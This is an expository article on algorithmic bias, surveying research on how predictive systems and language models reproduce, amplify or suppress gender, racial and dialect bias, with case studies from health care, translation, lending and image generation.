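# Algorithmic bias as a present harm: how AI systems reproduce social bias in their outputs

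## The claim that AI systems reproduce social bias

Algorithmic bias is a systematic skew in a computer system's output, and the term usually implies that the skew leaves some group worse off. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 real social care case notes about older people in London, prepared male and female versions of each that differed only in gender, and had four AI models summarise both. In one pair, Gemma, which Google released in 2024, described an 84-year-old Mr Smith as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Given the same note with the gender changed, it described Mrs Smith as "independent and able to maintain her personal care".

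That pair is extreme, but the pattern ran through Gemma's summaries. The word "disabled" appeared 19 times, 18 of them about men, and "unable" appeared 373 times about men and 276 times about women. The gap in words about physical health was much smaller, around 5%. Rickman searched all the summaries for diagnoses missing from the original notes and found only 18, so Gemma was mostly leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing illnesses. The women's summaries were more positive in tone, which is a problem because councils allocate care by need. However, Rickman did not trace any summary's effect on an actual care decision, and Llama 3, a Meta model from the same year, showed no gender difference on any measure. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, which discusses the experiment, takes the contrast between the two models as a sign that the bias came from one model's training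 choices and was avoidable. That seems right, but the comparison does not show which choices made the difference.

The general claim behind such cases is that models learn social bias from records of what people have decided, said and written, then repeat it in their outputs, often about people who never appeared in the records. Social bias here means a systematic difference in how social groups fare or appear that has no good justification. Rickman's test is good evidence that the outputs are skewed, but much weaker evidence of where the skew came from. Outsiders can rarely check the source because developers often keep the exact training data to themselves, as Danks and London (2017) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*.

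The claim is also part of a wider debate over which dangers of AI deserve attention first. According to the immediate-risk view, the harms that AI does today are more urgent than possible future catastrophes. Reproduced bias is usually the main example, followed by deepfake pornography and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for this position.

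The rival existential-risk view holds that advanced AI could escape human control and end or permanently cripple humanity, and that preventing this is a priority. The best-known statement of this view is a single sentence that leading AI scientists and chief executives signed in May 2023. It placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A person can hold both worries, but many people who focus on immediate risks suspect that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments did not support this suspicion.

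### Predictive systems and language models

One of the two kinds of system in this debate is the predictive system, which gives a person a score or a label, such as a risk of fraud, that informs a decision. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, use the example of universities that forecast "student success". The university collects data on past students, and a learning program searches the data for patterns associated with success, however the university has defined it. This search is called training, and it produces the model. The model's output is a probability of success for each new student, which staff may use to decide whom to admit or who gets a mentor.

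Even a very simple program can reproduce a stereotype. In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson imagines a programmer who wants to sort people into good and bad with computers and records only their age. She trains the program by placing people whose skill she already knows on a line from young to old. To classify a new person, the program finds the five people closest in age and assigns the label that most of them have. If most of the older people in her examples were bad with computers, the program will label a retired software engineer as bad with computers too. The stereotype comes from how the examples are distributed by age, since the program only measures distances along the line and nobody wrote a rule about old people into the code.

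In pretraining, a language model learns from large amounts of text to continue a text one small piece at a time. In post-training, developers adjust the model with sample answers and with human or automated ratings so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. ChatGPT and Claude are products of both stages. Their output is text, such as a summary or a translation. The boundary between language models and predictive systems is loose, since an employer can ask a language model to score job applicants, as a predictive system would.

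Pretraining and post-training can have opposite effects on bias. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) studied translation from English into Italian, where the name of a profession usually has to take a masculine or feminine form. They replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in a standard set of test sentences, so that the English did not indicate the person's gender. Llama 2, a model with pretraining only, chose the masculine form in 85.3% of the cases where the software could detect a gender. After further pretraining on material for translation, the figure was 85.6%. After instruction tuning, a kind of post-training on example requests and answers, it fell to 75.2%.

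The tuned model also made better use of "he" and "she" where the English did contain them. Accuracy for women rose from 23.3% in Llama 2 to 52.0% in the tuned model, while accuracy for men fell from 80.8% to 72.9%. These models are small by current standards, so the percentages should not be applied to today's chatbots. But the results are fairly clean evidence that post-training can weaken a default from pretraining without removing it.

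### Four senses of "bias"

People who disagree about whether a system is biased are often using the word in different senses. In statistics, an estimate is biased if its errors lean in one direction. More broadly, bias is any systematic departure from a norm. Social bias is a narrower term for an unjustified difference in how a system treats or portrays social groups. Lawyers may use the word to mean illegal discrimination, for instance in hiring or lending. Danks and London stress that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another.

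Machine translation can reproduce gender bias when the source language doesn't specify gender. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) recounts an older demonstration in which Google Translate turned gender-neutral Turkish sentences into "She is a nurse. He is a doctor". In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) prepared 1,827 sentences that mention occupations in Basque, which has no grammatical gender, and tested how a range of systems translated them into Spanish and French. The translations still systematically favoured masculine forms, though the systems included newer models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as well as Google Translate.

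If some doctors are women, a translation system that always picks "he" is biased in the statistical sense, because all its errors run the same way. It also departs from a norm of translation by specifying a gender that the source left open. Spanish grammar has long used the masculine for a person of unknown gender, which can justify a masculine doctor. But that convention does not explain why the nurse comes out as "she", and it does not apply when the source gives the gender. Manna and colleagues show that in September 2025 ChatGPT translated a housekeeper whom the English sentence calls "he" with the feminine *la governante*, and a farmer whom it calls "she" with the masculine *il contadino*. That is social bias on any reasonable reading, since the stereotype overrode the information in the sentence. It is probably not illegal, because discrimination law mostly governs things like jobs,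 credit and housing, and a wrong pronoun in a translation does not by itself decide who gets them.

A photo program that mislabels one picture in a hundred at random is inaccurate, but it is not biased in any of the four senses, because its mistakes do not lean in any direction or fall on one group more than another. When errors cluster, however, the error rate itself can differ between groups. Face recognition, for example, has worked worse for people with darker skin or feminine features, and worse still for people with both, as Fazelpour and Danks note.

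True statistics about groups are the hardest case for this claim. Danks and London give American figures in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. A chatbot that reports those numbers correctly makes no statistical error. The professions are skewed relative to the population, but whether that skew is unjust depends on how it arose and what the right baseline would be, and the percentages don't show either.

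An AI system can cause harm when it uses a statistic about a group to judge one person. A hiring model that marks a woman down because few past engineers were women treats her worse for her sex, which employment law in many countries forbids. Yet if sex helps predict whatever the employer has recorded as success, a model that ignores it loses some accuracy. Danks and London describe this as a forced choice between two biases, one measured against a legal standard and the other against a statistical standard. They also suggest that developers might sometimes accept statistical bias to avoid moral bias, for example by deliberately training a model that allocates health care on unrepresentative data so that it does not preserve an unjust status quo.

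Johnson's toy program raises the same difficulty about data. Better data would help if the programmer sampled badly, or if her own prejudice led her to label capable older people as incapable. But if older people really are worse with computers on average, perhaps because of how society has treated them, careful sampling would give the program the same pattern. It would then be true that the data are accurate, but that would not answer the complaint that the program reproduces social bias.

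### Which biases a system can reproduce

Philosophers disagree about whether bias is bad by definition. Fazelpour and Danks use the word neutrally, for systematic deviation relative to some standard, and point out that the same student-success code could be unbiased at one university and biased at another. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) sets out the two main theories. Johnson defends the functional account, which defines a bias as whatever tips a system towards one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, human vision assumes that light comes from above, which usually helps. Thomas Kelly's rival account defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, which makes every bias a fault of some sort.

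Johnson's main example is a woman called Mary, who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. The first evaluator has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. The second sincerely professes equality but finds Mary somehow less suitable. The third is a program called MatGPT, which has learned from data on which past students went on to successful careers. All three reject her. On the functional account, all three have a bias because each concludes that Mary is unsuitable from the fact that she is a woman. Only the first evaluator needs a stated belief about women to reach that conclusion.

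The functional account of bias answers the common objection that software has no opinions and so cannot be prejudiced. But if every system that generalises from limited evidence is biased in this sense, calling a model biased is not yet a criticism, and the critic still has to say which norm the model violates. On Kelly's account, calling a model biased is already a criticism, so the critic has to identify the violated norm before using the word. The claim that AI systems reproduce social bias needs this step on either account, because "social bias" implies that a difference is unjustified. Until someone has argued for that judgment, the neutral term is "disparity", meaning a measured difference between groups.

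The best-known classification of the sources of bias predates today's machine learning. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about computer systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favour of others, distinguished three origins. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and attitudes that existed before the system. Their example was a program that applied the British Nationality Act of 1981, under which a man counted as the father of only his legitimate children while a woman was the mother of all of hers. The program reproduced this unequal treatment and would have continued to do so after a repeal unless someone rewrote it. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools. For example, a screen with room for only a few search results favours those at the top. Emergent bias appears in use, when people or circumstances no longer match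 what the designers had in mind. Danks and London describe a similar case, in which a health care system is moved from a research hospital to a rural clinic but still assumes the hospital's resources are available.

The word "reproduce" properly covers preexisting bias. In the nationality program, people wrote the unequal rule by hand. A trained model learns such a rule from its examples, and nobody has to intend it or even notice. An early program for screening applicants at St George's Hospital Medical School in London falls somewhere between the two. Its makers had closely studied how staff chose applicants. According to Johnson, an inquiry found in 1988 that the program unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. Technical and emergent bias can produce differences that no past record contained, so "reproduce" is the wrong word for those differences.

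Real cases mix these origins, however. When a system translates from Basque into Spanish, the task requires a choice of gender because of Spanish grammar, and associations from the training text influence that choice. Size also distinguishes reproduction in the strict sense, where outputs show a group difference about as large as the one in the training data, from amplification, where the difference is larger. Murillo and colleagues use a measure that equals zero when a system's share of feminine forms for an occupation matches the share of women in official employment figures for the Basque Country, and one when it is twice that share. This measure compares outputs with the workforce, but the models learned from text, in which the share of women may be quite different. A masculine skew relative to the workforce could therefore either match the skew in the text or exaggerate it.

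## How social bias enters a model

Some standard medical formulas, including one for kidney function, have contained a correction for the patient's race. Such corrections have often put Black patients at a disadvantage, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians. Anyone who reads such a formula can find the term for race and argue for removing it, but a trained model has no such term to find. The model consists of numbers called parameters, perhaps a few dozen in a simple risk score and billions in a language model. Training adjusts them in many small steps that bring the model's outputs closer to the examples in its training data.

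A bias is "embedded" in a model when these numbers together produce an unjustified difference between groups, even though nobody wrote a rule about any group. In Johnson's toy program, the stereotype about older people lay in the positions of the examples along a line. In a larger model, it may lie in thousands of parameters that also serve other functions. Researchers can test for an embedded bias by comparing the model's responses across a range of people or texts, without knowing which parameters matter. Further training changes the numbers, so an embedded bias is not necessarily permanent.

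Training fits a model to whatever patterns reduce its error, without distinguishing medical facts from the effects of past prejudice. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on the choices people make before and during training.

### Who is in the records, and what the records contain

Models that diagnose skin conditions from photographs have learned mostly from pictures of light skin, and they do worse on dark skin. More pictures of dark skin would help only up to a point, because the dermatologists who label them are also less accurate on dark skin, as *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes.

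A model can serve a group poorly if the group supplies few of the training examples, because training usually minimises the average error over all examples. If a group supplies 5% of them, even large errors on that group add little to the average. A risk score can also fit the population of a region well overall but some people in it badly. European doctors use SCORE2 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers divided Europe into four regions and adjusted the score to the average risk in each. Dutch researchers later found that it worked less well for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin, according to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*.

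Even a balanced sample can contain skewed measurements. Hospitals estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood with a pulse oximeter, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the device misses low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Any model that uses these readings as input also takes in their error.

Police records have a similar defect, because they show whom the police caught. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle that compared drug arrests with surveys and street observation. Police there were more likely to arrest Black people who delivered drugs than white people who did, because of where the police concentrated their resources.

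### The choice of target

Developers of a predictive system have to choose a target, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. The records often don't include what the developers care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The best-documented case of a bad proxy comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 paper by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

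Outsiders who audit commercial software usually see only its outputs, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores and the target, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. A score at or above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted a doctor to consider it. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. If the score measured need equally well for everyone, Black and white patients with the same score would be about equally ill.

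The program did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs for the next year, and was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Possible reasons include poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, and distrust of doctors. Whatever the causes, Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

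They then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. For patients at or above the 97th percentile, the table gives their share of all costs, their share of all active chronic conditions, and the share of them who were Black.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
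| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which was also sicker. The study's most quoted figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used actual illness counts from the year being predicted, which no model has in advance, so the near doubling is probably a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

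The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Changing the prediction target to a combination of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Most of the industry predicted costs, so the developers had not been obviously careless. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is an efficient summary of need and is already in many datasets.

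The study did not name the program, but two New York State officials did when they wrote to its owner, UnitedHealth. MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, from the subsidiary Optum. Researchers have since looked for ways to detect a bad target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returns to the same cost problem and reports that a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased target.

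In 2024 the federal health department (HHS) also adopted a rule against discrimination through tools that support patient care decisions. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age and certain other traits. A provider might well have listed Impact Pro, because its inputs included age and sex, but checking inputs would be a poor way to find its racial bias, which came from the prediction target. The rule's general ban on discrimination is broad enough to cover such a case. It is uncertain how strictly the government will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology warned before the compliance deadline that policy changes had made the department's intentions less clear. In June 2026 the department announced that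 a court had struck down provisions on gender identity but that the core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026).

### Why deleting race or gender is not enough

A model without a field for race can still treat racial groups differently if its other fields carry the same information. An address often predicts race fairly accurately, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*.

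Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past applicants from each of two postcodes. Northside has 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, and Southside has the reverse. In both places, loan officers approved 60% of group A and 30% of group B, although the two groups were equally able to repay. They therefore approved 540 applicants in Northside (480 plus 60) and 360 in Southside (120 plus 240).

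The lender now deletes the group field and trains a model to predict approval from the postcode alone. Everyone in Northside gets a score of 54% and everyone in Southside gets 36%. The average score is then:

- Group A: 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 36 = 50.4%
- Group B: 0.2 × 54 + 0.8 × 36 = 39.6%

So 10.8 points of the original 30-point gap remain. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 50%, the gap in approvals grows to 60 points, because only Northside applicants score that high, and 80% of group A and 20% of group B live there. Adding first names or schools to the data could separate the groups more finely and bring the average scores closer to the old 60% and 30%.

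The lender could also delete the postcode, but almost any useful field may correlate with group membership to some degree. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of parole, where a count of previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing and plea bargaining, even though it looks neutral. Developers who rely on deleting tainted fields must then either remove nearly everything or keep biased data.

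Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out when deleting a field can nevertheless help. Two people may have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, the person living there has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences there lead to the same record. That person is also more likely to be arrested again. A model trained to predict arrests will therefore use the neighbourhood to raise the risk score of the person who is less likely to offend.

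When a model's target is only a proxy for the true outcome, a field may be correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other, with the other inputs held fixed. Under fairly mild mathematical assumptions, leaving that field out makes the model better at predicting the true outcome but worse at predicting the proxy.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on the synthetic patient data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one on all 150 available inputs and the other on only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. Because the larger model had both past costs and demographic details, the comparison does not isolate the effect of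 removing race.

The criminal justice analysis is less conclusive. It used 25,918 felony arrests from one American county, but had to simulate who really reoffended because nobody has that information. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about crime and hurt under others. A developer with only arrest data cannot tell which assumption is right.

### How word associations become directions

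A language model's training text is full of signals of gender and postcode, even though the model has no field for either. To compute with words, the model represents each one as a list of numbers called a vector, or word embedding. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than "engineer" does, the vectors come to reflect that difference.

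In a simplified embedding with two numbers per word, "he" might be (2, 1) and "she" (−2, 1). Subtracting "she" from "he" gives (4, 0), a direction that points from female to male. If "engineer" is (1, 3) and "nurse" is (−1, 3), they differ only along this direction, with "engineer" on the male side and "nurse" on the female side. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word, but the same subtraction works, and a word's position along the resulting direction measures its association with gender.

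In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that word embeddings systematically linked gender to occupations. Their best-known example was an analogy in which man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker. *Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts this result among the early evidence of stereotypes in language systems. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan found that embeddings also reproduced associations that psychologists had measured in people. For instance, names common among white Americans lay closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans did.

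Not every association between a word and a gender is a bias. "Mother" is female by definition, while "nurse" is not, even though most nurses are women.

The systems of that period gave each word one fixed vector. A current language model starts from such vectors and recomputes them at each layer using the surrounding text, producing vectors called hidden states. Context can therefore override an association, as when a sentence makes clear that the nurse is a man, but associations from training still influence the model where the context doesn't settle the matter.

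### Which texts the filters remove

Before training a model, developers filter out text that appears to be offensive, badly written or in a foreign language, and these filters can remove more of one group's writing than another's. The clearest evidence concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Many, but not all, Black Americans use it, as do some other people. Speakers can say "he running" where standard American English has "he is running".

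*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 open collections of training text with a classifier that estimates whether a document is in African American Language. In RedPajama, a widely used collection, the classifier flagged 0.007% of documents, or seven in every 100,000. The highest share was 0.18%, in a later, lightly filtered version of RedPajama. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational material, had 0.0009%.

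The true shares may be lower still. When three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 flagged texts from a collection called C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half, regardless of the classifier's confidence score. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The classifier was trained on Twitter data, so it may also have missed documents that a speaker would recognise as the dialect.

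Much of the dialect that remains in C4 is also unnatural. The readers judged that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and some were advertisements from corporate accounts that imitated it. The readers rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but that figure is weak because they hardly agreed on which texts did so.

Deas and colleagues found that a list of banned words removed about 8% of all documents from C4, but 37% of those that a classifier had flagged as African American English. They also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to keep standard English. Filters are only part of the cause, however. Most of the 16 scored transcripts of everyday speech higher than song lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts are available online. It is unclear whether the same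 holds for the leading commercial models, because their training data are secret.

The dialect is harder for trained models to predict, as expected if they had seen little of it in training. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine open models that had only been pretrained the same reasoning problems in the dialect and in standard English. On average, the models assigned roughly 43% less probability to each next piece of text in the dialect version. Yang also measured how training on each text would change the models' parameters. The changes from the two versions of one problem were less similar in direction than the changes from two unrelated problems in standard English.

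Deleting 15% of the characters from the standard version had almost the same effect, so that comparison is less damning than it sounds. The models treat the dialect much like damaged text. Yang did not train any models, so the experiment cannot show that the dialect's scarcity in the training data is the cause.

### What raters and reward models prefer

In post-training, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers and then train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters look down on a way of writing, or the reward model scores it too low, the language model can learn a bias against it even if no rater states one.

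*Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested reward models on texts in African American English and standard English. According to Haq and Saldías's summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models frequently scored African American English lower and steered conversations towards standard English. Their accuracy, measured as agreement with human preferences, was also about 4% lower on average for African American English.

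Yang's later results are less uniform. Yang gave ten reward models the same problems in both varieties, each with the same correct answer, so an impartial model would score both versions equally. Eight showed a significant gap, but its direction depended on the task. Problems about algorithms scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in the dialect. All the gaps were small. When Yang scored single words without context, those found only in dialect texts scored higher than those found only in standard texts.

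These findings do not directly contradict *Rejected Dialects*, because Yang kept the answer fixed, while *Rejected Dialects* also compared continuations written in the two varieties. Together, the results support the claim that reward models are sensitive to dialect, but not that they always penalise it. A preference for standard English is also not always a fault. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in standard English. Giving the same correct answer a lower score because of how the user phrased the question is much harder to defend.

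### Where bias sits inside a model

One possible cause is the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces before the model processes it. Tokenizers learn these pieces from mostly standard text, so they cut African American English into slightly more pieces, about 0.07 more per word. Yang made nine models read text character by character, which removes this difference. The gap in accuracy between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The cause must therefore lie at least partly in the models' parameters.

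Yang then recorded the model's hidden state just before it answered each problem, and trained a simple classifier to tell from that state alone which variety the problem was in. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time for all nine models, compared with 50% for guessing. It stayed above 86% even with character-by-character reading. So the models carry information about the user's dialect when they answer, although the dialect is irrelevant to the solution.

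This result locates a signal of group membership but does not show that the signal carries a stereotype. A model may need to recognize the dialect to understand the question, and a classifier can read information from hidden states even if the model never uses it. Removing the signal and checking whether the answers improve would provide stronger evidence. The models lost about three percentage points of accuracy on the dialect versions, more than on translations or text with random typing errors, but that does not show that this signal caused the loss.

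The associations can also survive when a model's answers look neutral. Lan and colleagues tested Qwen3, a small open model from Alibaba, with questions that did not contain enough information to tell whether the man or the woman was meant. Its answers showed almost no lean towards the stereotype, with a bias score of 0.14, where zero is ideal. The researchers then compared the probabilities the model gave to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences about gender. On two standard tests, it favoured the stereotyped version 57.5% and 67.5% of the time, where an even split would be 50%. They also trained a small add-on to weaken such associations, but it lowered these figures only to 56.3% and 67.0%.

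## From a biased model to biased outputs

To write the next word, a language model computes a probability for every option, and a separate rule then picks one. Changing only this rule can change how biased the text is, even when the associations inside the model stay the same.

Suppose 70% of the training sentences about nurses use "she", and a model has learned this share exactly. The model writes "she" 70% of the time if it samples words in proportion to their probabilities, but 100% of the time if it always picks the more likely word, even with the same parameters and training text. In the second case, amplification, measured as the share in the outputs minus the share in the data, is 30 percentage points. For an occupation that leans male, the calculation uses the share of "he".

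Many systems use a rule between these extremes. They raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescale the results to add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, the rule squares them, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, and the share of "she" rises from 70% to 84% (0.49 / 0.58), an amplification of 14 percentage points.

Outputs can also show a smaller group difference than the data, which is suppression. If they show a difference that the data lack, or one that runs the other way, that is new bias. Some made-up shares of "she" illustrate all four relations:

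| Relation | Share in the training text | Share in the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 70% | 70% |
| Amplification | 70% | 100% |
| Suppression | 70% | 55% |
| New bias | 50% | 80% |

The relation does not show whether the outputs are fair, or even accurate. If women are 90% of a country's nurses but 70% of the nurses in the training text, a model that raises the share to 90% in its outputs matches the workforce better than one that reproduces the 70%.

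### How much amplification is real

The best-known early measurement of amplification comes from image recognition. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label photographs with an activity and the kind of person doing it. The cook was a woman in 66% of the training photographs of cooking. When the model labeled new photographs from the same collection, it labeled the cook a woman 84% of the time, an amplification of 18 percentage points.

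Cooking was an extreme case. The average amplification across 212 activities was 5 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. It was larger, averaging 7.2 points, for activities in which one gender already made up more than 70% of the training examples.

The likely reason resembles the nurse example. The model can go by the picture when a photograph shows the cook clearly, but when the cook is blurred or turned away, it relies on the link between cooking and women. Because it has to give a single best answer, it answers "woman" in nearly all the doubtful cases. If it could tell the cook's gender in half of the photographs and answered "woman" in all the others, it would answer "woman" 83% of the time.

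Zhao and colleagues then forced the model's predictions for each activity to stay close to the gender shares in the training data. This removed about 40% of the average amplification with almost no loss of accuracy. But the correction was meant only to match the training data, so even a perfect version would still have labeled the cook as a woman in two thirds of the pictures.

Some of the amplification that researchers measure may come from a poor comparison. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) studied Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a short description, or prompt, into a picture. The researchers used prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" for 62 occupations and compared the share of women in the generated pictures with the share in training images whose captions mentioned the same occupation. The generated pictures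 were on average 12.57 points more skewed.

However, people tend to mention gender in a caption when it is unusual for the job. In the training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated the gender, against 30% of the captions for men. The researchers' prompts never stated it. A fairer comparison therefore uses only the captions that resemble the prompts, and the gap shrinks as the match improves:

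| Training images in the comparison | Amplification |
|---|---|
| All images with the occupation in the caption | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 points |

When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure makes the model look a little less biased than it is, because many of the captions include "man" or "woman" and the model's output nearly always matches. For captions without such words, amplification was 2.05 points.

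So Stable Diffusion mostly reproduced what it had learned from captions of the same kind. But users may well type short prompts without a gender, and they would still see pictures more skewed than the training collection as a whole. The criticism mainly changes the explanation of the skew, though it also suggests a remedy, which is to rewrite captions to resemble real prompts.

### What post-training does to the pattern

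Few language models allow the same comparison, but the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI do, because their training text is public. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched the training text of an early OLMo model for 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in the same sentences. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words, and "homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%.

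The pretrained model followed these shares closely and slightly exaggerated the shortage of women. The post-trained versions mentioned women more often, which is suppression, but the stereotyped differences between occupations remained. Thaler and colleagues had to prompt the pretrained model with unfinished sentences and the others with questions, so some of the apparent suppression may come from a mismatch like the one in the Stable Diffusion study.

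In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had a newer OLMo model, OLMo 3, write short life stories about people in 15 occupations after each stage of training. The prompts did not give the people's gender. Post-training used example answers first, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally tasks that a computer can check.

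The odds of a female main character (the chance of a woman divided by the chance of a man) rose at every stage. They were 2.31 times the pretrained model's odds after the example answers, 2.77 times after the pairs and 3.14 times after the checkable tasks. If half of the pretrained model's main characters in a job were women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to about 76%. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, the share of women was higher in the stories than in the American workforce.

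The example answers do not explain this rise. They contained 7.7% more female words than male words overall, but most of their mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. A model that reproduced those mentions would have moved towards male characters, so the shift looks like a new bias relative to the examples. Some tests of hiring decisions show a similar reversal. The pairs of answers from the next stage could account for part of the later increase, but Gadhia and colleagues did not audit them.

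Even so, the order of the occupations stayed the same, with carpenters the least likely to be women and secretaries the most. When the prompt stated the character's gender, post-training also reversed a gap in variety. The stories about women had varied more in content than the stories about men, but post-training added much more variety to the stories about men, which then varied more. A developer who checked only the number of female characters would miss this reversal.

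The bias in a model's outputs depends on the task as well as the stage of training. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared models with a survey about 22 occupational and domestic roles in four countries. When asked directly who fills a role, the models gave answers close to those of local people. When they wrote scripts and stories in local languages, their gender associations were more extreme and often shifted towards men, notably in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili. Instructions to correct the shift sometimes skewed the outputs towards women instead. The paper compared outputs with public opinion rather than training text, so it does not show that the models amplified bias in their training data.

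The nurse example also simplifies by assuming that a model learns a separate gender share for every word. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) tested this assumption on speech translation models. The training data leaned masculine, but none of the models closely followed its gender shares term by term. Instead, they seem to have learned a general lean towards the masculine.

### From online media to résumés

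*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) traces a stereotype about the ages of women and men from media through models to outputs. American census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. This makes age unusually useful for tracing bias, since most stereotypes can't be checked against such a clear standard.

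For the media, the researchers analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men in every collection. The gap also held for celebrities whose real ages were known, so raters' impressions cannot fully explain it. Female celebrities were 6.5 years younger than male ones on the film site IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. Part of this gap may accurately reflect whom the film industry hires, but it is still a poor guide to the ages of working women in general.

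The researchers used nine models that had learned from internet text to score 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, categories that scored as more male also tended to score as older, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

To study the outputs, the researchers asked ChatGPT in June 2024 to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o mini, a small model of that time. Applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

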